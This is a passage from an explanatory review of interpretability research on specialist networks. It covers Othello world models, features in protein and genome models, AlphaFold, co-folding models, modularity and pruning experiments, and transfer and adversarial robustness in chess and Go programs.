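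Other papers more readily credit the Othello network with a world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes striking evidence that it maintains an internal board, while *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) attributes to it a hidden model of both the board and the rules. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for an internal board than for a general version of the rules.

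Heuristics and a world model are compatible here, although Quanta sets them against each other. The local rules describe how the network works out the board state, and the interventions show that its predictions depend on that state. Mitchell suggests a harder test of whether a network could adapt to Othello on a 10 by 10 board, which has 36 more playable squares. A network with separate rules for each part of the board would have to learn new rules for all 36, while one with a general procedure would mainly need to learn where the new squares are.

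## Do networks trained on proteins and genomes learn concepts biologists recognise?

Networks trained on proteins and DNA contain features for binding sites, gene boundaries and many other things biologists have names for. As with Othello, it is less clear whether the networks compute these features from general principles or from many local patterns. The question is harder to settle in biology because biologists have no complete set of rules to compare a network with.

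### What these networks read and predict

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and each link in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model processes the sequence of residues much as other language models process words. Most of the research concerns ESM-2, which learned only from sequences, without data on shape or function. According to *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), its training hides about 15% of the residues, and the network predicts them from the others.

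Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, similarly reads a stretch of DNA and predicts the next letter.

A structure predictor predicts the positions of a protein's atoms. AlphaFold 2, from DeepMind, takes as input the protein's sequence and an alignment, which lines up related sequences residue by residue. Alignments help because residues that touch tend to evolve together. If a mutation changes one, a matching change in the other can restore the fit. ESMFold uses ESM-2's activations in place of an alignment. Newer co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, also predict where a small molecule (a ligand) attaches to the protein.

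### Matching features to known sites

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2 and got 10,240 features from each layer's 320 neurons. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators label binding sites, structural regions and other parts of proteins.

Simon and Zou scored each match by F1, which combines precision and recall, but they had to change how they measured recall. One feature is active at two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of residues long. All its activations are inside the domain, so its precision is 1. But it covers only 1.1% of the labelled residues, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. They therefore measured recall as the share of domains in which a feature is active at least once. For this feature that share is 100%, so its F1 rises to 1.

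A feature matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. By this fairly lenient standard, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Part of the gap exists because there were 32 times as many features as neurons, and the proportions that matched were closer, at 25% and 14%. The range of concepts is better evidence, since the features covered 143 and the neurons only 15. Having more features also makes chance matches more likely, but an equally large set of features from a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched no Swiss-Prot concepts. Hundreds of those features did match single amino acids, so features that match single amino acids reveal little about what ESM-2 learned.

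Larger networks match more concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same number of features for two sizes of ESM-2. The version with 3 billion weights matched 233 of 476 concepts, while the one with 8 million matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder.

Simon and Zou also tested whether some features affect ESM-2's predictions. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this repeat. When the researchers strengthened these features at one glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three residues later. Features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers strengthened them. This is good evidence that ESM-2 uses the three repeat features in its predictions, but the repeat is a much simpler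 pattern than a binding site.

Laboratory measurements provide a check that does not depend on database labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with measurements of how mutations affect a protein. The protein lost more function when a mutation silenced a feature linked to a known function at more positions. The features had not been fitted to those measurements.

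### Genes and protein structure in a DNA model

Evo 2 reads only DNA, but some of its features correspond to parts of proteins. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2026) reports features associated with helices and sheets, the two most common local shapes in proteins. Other features mark sites where gene-controlling proteins attach to DNA, or stretches of viral DNA within bacterial genomes.

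Some features mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that code for protein, and introns, the stretches between them. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that these boundaries guide how the cell joins the exons together, so a mutation there can disrupt the protein. The features for exons and introns in human DNA also worked on a segment of the woolly mammoth's genome.

Another feature responds to mutations that shift how a gene is read. Cells read the coding part of a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies an amino acid. Adding or removing one letter shifts all the later triplets and usually ruins the protein. The feature becomes active immediately after such a mutation, and it responds less to mutations that do less harm. Evo 2 therefore seems to keep track of the triplets, much as the Othello network keeps track of discs that its input doesn't show.

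These results show that features are associated with labels, but they do not establish that Evo 2's predictions depend on those features. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found sparse features more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 tests, but not in the other 13.

### Features without a label

Protein features are harder to check than Othello probes, which can be tested against a program that computes the exact colour of every disc. When a protein feature doesn't match a database, it may reflect something the curators missed. Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found. Other catalogues are also incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a major database of short functional patterns had only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying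 each one takes slow laboratory work.

An unlabelled feature may be a real pattern, a mixture of several patterns or an artefact of the autoencoder. To tell these apart, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and then use its descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate those features. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and it barely depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. Many unlabelled features are therefore consistent enough to describe. They may not be important, however, because a description that only names a family of related proteins could also predict activation well.

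The number of features does not show how many concepts a network has learned. Biohub, a research organisation that now develops the ESM models, has published 16,384 features with descriptions for ESMC, the successor to ESM-2. Its *ESMC SAE Overview* notes that a small set might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger set might have separate ones for zinc, iron and calcium.

Simon and Zou found a feature that marks one residue in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. They looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, which did list a Nudix motif. The feature had therefore revealed a missing label in Swiss-Prot, but nothing new to biology. Another feature suggests unlabelled binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, but nobody has yet confirmed them.

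Features can also help to classify proteins whose function is unknown. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, trained a simple classifier on ESMC's features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. Given only which features were most active, the classifier was right 78.9% of the time. BLASTp, a standard search for similar sequences, was right 80.5% of the time overall and about 92% of the time when it found a match, but it found no match for 12.6% of the enzymes. The features are most useful for these unmatched enzymes, where the correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions 62.1% of the time.

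Hu and colleagues also removed whole classes from the classifier's training and tested whether it could predict the broad type of reaction for those classes. It was right in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used short runs of amino acids and 14.3% for guessing. So the features seem to contain some information about chemistry that applies beyond a single class. The team also lists 169,859 uncharacterised groups of proteins that may be enzymes, but it chose them by keywords in database entries rather than by using the features.

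### Does ESM-2 predict contacts from stored motifs?

Researchers can use ESM-2 to work out which residues of a protein touch, even though its training included no structures. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) considered three explanations. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding, a separate model of each protein family, or a large collection of motifs, which are pairs of short segments that tend to touch.

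ESM-2 does better on proteins with many similar sequences in its training data, which already counted against the physical explanation, because physics applies equally to a protein without relatives. The team also examined 18 protein variants that lack part of the normal chain. One variant of myoglobin lacks two helices, which would expose the water-repelling residues they normally cover, so the protein would probably not keep its shape. Yet ESMFold, AlphaFold 2 and a third predictor all predicted almost the same shape as the corresponding part of complete myoglobin. They made similar errors on many of the other variants, often with fairly high confidence.

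To find out what ESM-2 itself had learned about contacts, the team replaced each residue with each of the 20 amino acids and recorded how the predictions changed at every position. If changing one residue strongly affects the prediction at another, the two probably touch. On average, 80% of the long-range contacts this method ranked highest were correct, compared with 67% for a simpler statistical model fitted to alignments. A small predictor trained on ESM-2's attention weights reached 87%.

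The team then hid all of a protein except two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded structure, and gradually revealed more of the sequence. Revealing the residues next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing the same number at random, whereas residues from anywhere in the protein should help if ESM-2 had to identify the whole protein family. For segments 15 residues apart, about 16 neighbours on each side were enough to recover half of the contacts.

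ESM-2 often recovered contacts suddenly as more residues became visible. In one protein, it did not predict a contact between two helices when it could see 13 neighbours on each side, but predicted it completely with 14. Among pairs of segments 15 residues apart whose contacts eventually returned, one extra residue raised recovery by more than half in 82% of cases. This is strong evidence for stored motifs, because a network that calculated physical forces would be unlikely to switch from no contact to full contact when given one more residue.

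These motifs resemble the Othello network's local rules, and they may be reusable, since different protein families can share them. Biohub (2026) claims that ESMC is a "world model of protein biology" and has internalised the rules behind how proteins work. As evidence, it reports that proteins designed with its models worked in the laboratory despite having little similarity to known sequences. But new combinations of stored motifs could also produce such proteins. Zhang and colleagues ran their masking experiment on ESM-2, not ESMC, so repeating it on the newer model would be a useful test.

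### Did AlphaFold learn an energy function?

In nature, a protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 has learned to score how well a sequence fits a shape, and that it needs the alignment of related sequences mainly to find a good shape among an enormous number of possible ones. They call this score an "energy", but it is a score that is best near the real structure rather than a physical quantity.

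To test this, they gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence, no alignment and a candidate shape called a decoy. AlphaFold can accept known structures of related proteins as templates, and they entered the decoy as one. They hid the amino acids in the template and most of their side chains, so that AlphaFold could not simply compare sequences. They then scored the decoy as

score = C₁ × C₂ × S

where C₁ and C₂ are AlphaFold's two confidence measures and S is the similarity between the decoy and the structure AlphaFold outputs. S is needed because AlphaFold may change the decoy, in which case its confidence applies to a different shape.

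The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The rank correlation between the score and the decoys' true quality averaged 0.925. It was 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function in the program Rosetta. AlphaFold ranked the decoys well even though it predicted these proteins' structures poorly when given neither an alignment nor a template. Those predictions had an average similarity to the real structures of only 0.408 out of 1.

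AlphaFold might have memorised some of these proteins during training. However, selecting decoys by its scores also found better ones than any method entered in the same task at CASP14, a competition based on newly determined structures. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

The energy interpretation may fail for the myoglobin variant, because a physical energy function should penalise the exposed residues, but AlphaFold kept the shape. However, AlphaFold had an alignment in that test, which may have biased its prediction towards the complete protein, so the two results are compatible. A later study, *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, also supports a learned energy function, though one unlikely to resemble the natural function except near its lowest points. AlphaFold may therefore recognise a good shape without being able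 to calculate how a protein would behave far from one.

### From charge to distance

Roney and Ovchinnikov tested only AlphaFold's inputs and outputs. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, changed the activations inside the predictors ESMFold, OpenFold (an open copy of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1 (a co-folding model similar to AlphaFold 3). Each predictor has a long stack of blocks that keeps one list of activations for every residue and another for every pair of residues.

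The team patched activations from a hairpin, in which two strands lie side by side, into a part of another protein that normally forms two helices. They also patched helices into hairpins. When they replaced both the residue and pair activations in every block of ESMFold, the donor's shape appeared in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts across both directions. They then used the successful cases to find which blocks mattered. Patching the residue activations worked only in the first few blocks, while patching the pair activations worked from about the middle onwards.

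The early blocks transfer information such as electric charge from the residues to the pairs. Opposite charges attract, and they often help to hold a hairpin's strands together. The team found a direction v for charge by subtracting the average activations of negative residues from those of positive ones. For the two helices, they then used

h′ = h + αv on one helix, and h′ = h − αv on the other

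where h holds a residue's activations and α sets the strength. This made hairpins form in all three networks. In ESMFold, giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

In the late blocks, a linear probe predicted the distance between two residues from the pair activations with an r² of about 0.9. Moving the activations towards a shorter distance also produced hairpins. OpenFold and ESMFold share much of this representation. After a linear conversion, OpenFold's pair activations produced hairpins in ESMFold in up to 15% of cases, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own.

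These interventions are much stronger evidence that a network uses a concept than the matches between features and labels are. But they involve regions of only about 12 to 25 residues, and many attempts failed. The altered structures also had low confidence scores, and some had overlapping atoms or breaks in the chain.

*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to examine which information ESMFold takes from ESM-2 and which it computes itself. Information about sites such as an enzyme's active residues was clearest at the end of ESM-2 and faded in the later blocks, which carried more information about how deeply a residue is buried.

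The largest gain was for contacts. The team measured how often a probe ranks a touching pair of residues above one that doesn't touch, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding ESMFold's features to activations from ESM-2's last layer raised this score by 0.318, while adding shuffled features changed it by about 0.01. However, the comparison left out ESM-2's attention weights, which are a good source of contacts according to Zhang and colleagues' results. The gain therefore shows that ESMFold makes contacts easier to read, but it doesn't show that ESM-2 lacks the information.

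### Ligands that stay after their binding site has gone

Co-folding models often predict the same position for a ligand after researchers destroy the site that holds it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the molecule ATP. All four placed ATP in roughly the right position on the normal enzyme.

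The team then ran three tests, each changing every residue in the binding site. Replacing them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed the side chains that hold ATP, including positive charges that attract it. Replacing them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, filled the site. The third test replaced each residue with one that had very different properties.

All four models kept ATP in its usual position in the glycine test. This is the weakest of the three tests, because an empty pocket still has room for a ligand. The phenylalanine test leaves almost no room, yet RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP entirely inside the site, and the other two models moved it only partly. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

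CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the tests on MEK1 with an inhibitor, which was not in the data. Three models placed the inhibitor correctly on the normal protein, and their placement barely changed in any of the three tests. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even on the normal protein. The team also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 other pairs of proteins and ligands. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed where they were.

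A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, so leaving it in the pocket does not necessarily mean the model predicts binding. The confidence score, which should reveal this problem, was little help. Among predictions scoring above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the changes, compared with 78% for the normal proteins.

The models responded more to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added chemical groups to a sugar in steps, making it bulkier and less able to form the bonds that hold it in the binding site. Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first addition, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 kept it near the site even after the last addition.

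Boltz-1 is also one of the networks in which Lu and colleagues could create hairpins by changing charge. So it uses charge when it folds a short piece of protein, but can leave ATP in place after the charges that attracted the ATP have gone. Lu and colleagues' artificial changes may be stronger than any a mutation produces. Still, the two results suggest that a network can represent a physical property and use it for one prediction without applying it everywhere physics requires.

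## Are a network's skills separate parts or shared structure?

A network's skills can be either, depending on what "separate" means. A skill is separable if it sits in parts of the network that someone can remove or copy without disturbing the rest. It is independently learnable if a network can learn it without learning others. People call both properties modularity, but neither implies the other. For example, two games may each be learnable alone and still share the same weights in a network trained on both.

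AlphaZero's success at chess, shogi and Go shows only that one general method can learn each game separately, because Silver and colleagues trained a different network for each. They changed only the amount of exploration noise between games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), even the input and output layers differ between games, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

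One network can learn several games. In *AlphaViT* (2024), networks trained on Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello together often played about as well as networks trained on a single game, though they were slightly weaker at Othello. These scores don't show whether a network uses any of the same internal structure for different games.

### One network with several sets of rules

Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato looked for such sharing in *MetaOthello*, using four versions of Othello.

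| Version | Legal moves | Effect on trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Moves that trap an enemy disc | All of them flip |
| NoMidFlip | Same as Classic | Only the two at the ends of the trapped line flip |
| DelFlank | Squares next to one of the player's own discs | They disappear |
| Iago | Same as Classic, but with the squares' names shuffled | All of them flip |

The networks had the same size as Li and colleagues' Othello network. Some trained on 20 million random games of one version, and others on 40 million games, half from each of two versions. The team scored their predictions with

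α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P holds the correct move probabilities, Q the network's, and U gives every move the same probability. D measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Suppose 8 of 64 possible moves are legal. Guessing evenly among all 64 is 3 bits away from the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 16 moves, including the 8 legal ones, is 1 bit away, so its α is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

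Every network scored above 0.98. The score for Classic was 0.995 when the network learned it alone and 0.991 or 0.992 when it also learned another version. A network can therefore learn each of the four versions on its own, and learning two together lowers the score only slightly.

The team then trained a separate board probe for each version in the mixed networks. In DelFlank games, changing a network's activations with the Classic probe altered its predictions almost as effectively as using DelFlank's own probe. The same was true for NoMidFlip. If the network kept two unconnected boards, the Classic probe should have had little effect. The team changed the activations at all eight layers at once, which may have hidden smaller differences, but the result is good evidence that these games share a board representation.

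Iago is a harder case because the same word refers to different squares in the two games. The probe directions for Classic and Iago had an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. Rotating one game's directions together, without changing the angles between them, raised the similarity to 0.98. Fitting a rotation to random directions would give 0.68, so the match is much better than chance.

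The team also found a single rotation Ω that worked across layers. They gave the network a Classic game, replaced the activations h at one layer with

h′ = Ωh

and let the remaining layers continue. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, α was −2.9, far worse than guessing. The method failed only at the last layer, where accuracy fell as games grew longer because no later layers remained to process the rotated activations.

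A match after a rotation is strong evidence that the network organises both games in the same way. It is weaker evidence that the games share parts of the network, because two copies of one procedure, stored in different directions, could also match. Researchers could test for shared parts by removing the directions for one game and checking whether the network can still play the other.

### How the network chooses between rules

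A shared board creates a problem when the same list of moves is legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leads to different positions. The moves don't identify the game, so the best prediction is a mixture of the predictions for the two games. Suppose the games are equally likely, with 10 legal moves in Classic and 8 in NoMidFlip. A move legal only in Classic should get a probability of 0.5/10, or 5%. A move legal in both should get 0.5/10 + 0.5/8, or 11.25%.

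The network represents most of the board the same way for both games, but it represents squares differently where the games tend to disagree. In the last layer, the probability that the games disagree on a square explains 95% of the variation in how far apart their directions for that square are.

A small mechanism then selects the rules. The feed-forward part of layer 4 marks squares whose contents differ between the games. One attention head in layer 5 passes this information on, and that layer's feed-forward part processes it further. The team steered these three components on move lists that fit both games and measured the probability given to moves legal in only one of them. Classic moves initially received 48% of that probability. Steering towards Classic raised their share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 had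 no effect.

Removing the mechanism raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%, while the total for legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%. Some of the lost probability must have gone to moves illegal in both games, so the separation is imperfect. The choice of rules is still much more separable than the board.

The network trained on Classic and DelFlank is arranged differently. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be consistent with Classic at move 10, so keeping both possibilities open would rarely help the network. On longer move lists that fit both games, probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. Steering at layer 5 no longer changed which rules the network followed, but steering at layers 2 and 3 did. The team trained each network only once and always mixed two games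 equally, so the mechanism may be in different layers in other networks.

### A skill that depends on simpler skills

Some skills are very hard to learn alone. Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark demonstrated this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with artificial tasks. The network receives 64 binary digits, plus a few more that select a task. In each of four simple tasks, it must determine whether a particular set of four digits contains an odd number of 1s. In a combined task, it must do the same for all 16 of those digits.

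The simple answers are enough to solve the combined task. If the four sets contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the simple answers are odd, even, odd and even. The two odd counts add up to an even number, so the combined answer is even.

None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training also included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, usually within 200 million examples. Only a fifth of those examples came from the combined task.

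The task is hard because knowing 15 of the 16 digits reveals nothing about the answer, so a partial solution is no better than guessing. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the simple tasks only needs to combine four answers. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task faster than those with one, which fits this explanation. But the simple tasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, so building one answer on another can't be the only benefit.

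The team calls the task contrived and notes that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaZero likewise needed only chess to learn chess. But a narrow subject can still involve many different things to learn. AlphaZero's self-play began with random games and gradually became harder, and its evaluation reflected material before it reflected king safety. Some chess skills may therefore depend on others, although the order in which they appear doesn't prove it.

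### Can pruning isolate a skill?

If each skill had its own neurons, anyone could isolate it by pruning, which means deleting the other neurons. Michaud's team tested this on networks that had learned two combined tasks, each built from three simple tasks. The two used different digits. For each neuron, the team calculated

score = |average change in error on the wanted task when the neuron is removed|

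and deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first.

Pruning usually made performance on the wanted task fall quickly, but a little more training restored it. That training was too short to teach the task from nothing, so some of the original mechanism must have survived. In many networks, the unwanted task could also partly recover, even after the team had pruned as much as it could while keeping the wanted task. In others, pruning removed the unwanted task permanently. The networks differed only in size and random starting weights, so the skill alone does not determine whether it can be separated. Some neurons mattered to both combined tasks, even though the tasks shared no digits.

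Pruning worked better after the team trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on each neuron's weights:

penalty = λ Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

The outer sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favors switching off whole neurons over shrinking all of them slightly. Afterwards, the team could delete more neurons without losing the task it wanted to keep, and the other task did not recover at any level of pruning.

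The team also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, aiming to keep its ability to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning and retraining worked better than training a new model, even one trained to imitate a larger model. But after retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python.

This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, but much of the supposedly targeted pruning was close to random, which weakens the comparison. The team chose what to prune by estimating each part's importance, because testing every part would have taken too long. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects for neurons, but only 0.05 for the other parts it pruned, the individual numbers that layers pass to one another. The team also tested the pruned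 models only on Python, so the experiment shows how to make a small Python model but not whether pruning isolated the skill.

### Separate skills can share neurons

Even perfect pruning of neurons would miss some separable skills. Suppose one skill uses the number a, another uses the number b, and two neurons hold a + b and a − b. Deleting either neuron damages both skills. But the neurons' sum is 2a and their difference is 2b, so removing the direction for the sum would affect only the first skill.

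*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows that a network can have separable skills even when no specialised neurons are found. The team trained networks on eleven simple cognitive tasks, including responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For these two tasks, they measured how selectively each removal damaged the task it targeted. In one type of network, removing neurons scored 0, removing directions found by a rotation scored 0.37, and using a more flexible transformation raised the score to 0.47. This was a favourable test because the two tasks have no computation in common.

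Training can also encourage a network's skills to separate. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic rules, such as a + b and a(a + b), with a penalty for using many weights. Keeping only the weights most important to one rule largely preserved performance on that rule and worsened it on the others. The specialisation was strongest in the deepest layer, while early layers still served several rules. The team also connected the extracted parts in a new way to carry out a combined calculation without retraining, which is one of the few demonstrations that a skill can be reused as a part and not just removed.

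### How specialised are the parts of a chess network?

Leela has attention heads for particular pieces, but Jenner and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers, so no single region handles knights or rooks. A head's role can also change during a game. Monroe and colleagues show that one head in a newer Leela network follows the movements of many pieces early on but mostly the king's near the end.

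A part that looks specialised in one test may have a broader function. In *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026), Litman examined a head in a small version of Maia-3 that seemed to detect knight forks. Removing it lowered the score of forking moves by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in that layer changed the score by at most 0.14. But removing it barely affected forks by pawns and raised the score of pointless knight moves by 0.78. The head seems to specialise in knight moves in general, raising the scores of strong ones and lowering the scores of weak ones, rather than in the tactic people call a fork.

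This kind of test can miss a skill that is duplicated within the network. In the missed checkmate that Lin and colleagues traced, three features in different layers track the protecting bishop, and removing any one of them had little effect. Pushing against all three at twice the strength needed to remove them lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 0.7%. Pushing that hard does more than remove the information, so the result probably exaggerates the features' importance.

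These chess experiments examine how separable skills are within a network, and they show partial specialisation with a good deal of sharing and duplication. They don't establish which chess skills can be learned independently, because all these networks trained on whole games. The Othello versions could be learned independently even though a mixed network shared much of their structure, so sharing inside a chess network isn't evidence that its skills had to be learned together. A direct test would train one network only on positions that call for a knight fork and another on both those positions and ordinary games, then compare how quickly each learned to find forks.

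## How far does a specialist's knowledge carry beyond its training task?

A specialist's knowledge often carries over to unfamiliar positions in the same game, and sometimes to a related game or scientific task after further training. Evidence for more distant transfer is weak. Language models get better at mathematics after training on simple games, but they had already learned a lot from text, and training on other material can help about as much.

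A gain on a new task from earlier training has three possible explanations. The network may reuse concepts, for example by applying its detector for connected stones to a new game. The earlier training may have left the weights in a state that makes learning easier, even if no specific concept survives. Or a broad model, such as a language model, may already have had the ability, and the extra training only made it use that ability more reliably.

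These explanations predict different results. If the network reuses concepts, removing them should remove the gain. If it only has a better starting point, better-chosen random weights should help as much. If the ability was already there, quite different training should bring it out too.

### Unusual positions in the same game

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's choice of move in over 500 million positions. They left out positions where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour, or had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, which can happen after a pawn promotes. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

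| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Kings, 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of the rules carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its ability to choose good moves. Measuring agreement with Stockfish exaggerates the difference, though, because a player with three queens may have several winning moves, and the network may choose a different one from Stockfish. In puzzles with only one good move, the network found it in 67.7% of the unfamiliar positions and 70.5% of the ordinary ones.

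The network's results were less favourable in whole games. In a tournament of ordinary chess against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third, 115 rating points above Stockfish's level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces, it came fifth, 124 points below the same opponent. A lack of opening knowledge can't fully explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten turns of each Chess960 game for both sides.

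On Lichess, where the network played both people and programs, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and so play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. If so, the Stockfish tournament better measures how much strength the network lost. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a larger drop for a transformer with 9 million parameters, from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960, although Lichess rates the two games separately.

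The team also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 as White. Its tendency to capture pieces helped it as Black, although it had never trained on a game with that aim.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Tests on unusual positions measure average performance, which can hide a serious gap in what a network has learned. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture an enemy group by filling all the empty points next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring.

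Amateurs can beat the attacking program. It learned the attack by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was adding positions with such rings to KataGo's self-play training, which its developer had already started doing. The second was a more thorough version, with nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo trained against the attacks it found. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from nearby points. The team then trained new attackers against each program. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary,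 adds the December 2023 result with the larger search.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
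| Transformer, no special training | 65,536 | 78% |

The team estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move. All the attackers in the table used some form of ring. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

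The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo almost always beat the attackers it had already faced. One new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. However, each new attacker only had to vary the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these differences unimportant and can easily learn to defend against all of them, whereas KataGo seems to have learned the variants one at a time.

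KataGo's developer suggested that a convolutional network might judge a group's safety from local patterns, which fail for large rings. The transformer also lost, so convolution isn't the only possible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot will never exploit it. The latest network tested is from May 2024, so later versions may be more robust. The tests are still strong evidence that a network can play far better than any human even though its concept of safety doesn't cover cases an amateur would understand.

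### Transfer to related games

Networks that apply the same weights at every square are the easiest to transfer to another game, because they can play on a board of any size. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, used this design to transfer AlphaZero-style networks between dozens of games and variants. They matched inputs by meaning, so that the grid marking a player's pieces in one game corresponded to the grid marking them in the other.

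The researchers trained each network on one game for 20 hours. Without further training, it then played a new game against a network that had trained on that game for 20 hours. They then trained the transferred network on the new game for another 20 hours and repeated the match. A 50% win rate in the second match means that the earlier training made no difference.

Without extra training, networks usually lost almost every match in a different game. But a network trained on Minishogi, a version of shogi on a 5 by 5 board, won 97% of its games of full shogi. This result probably overstates how much of its training carried over, because games on small boards are faster to play, so 20 hours of training includes more of them. In Hex, a network trained on the 9 by 9 board won every game on the 13 by 13 board, but one trained on the 13 by 13 board won fewer than 1% of its games on the 9 by 9 board.

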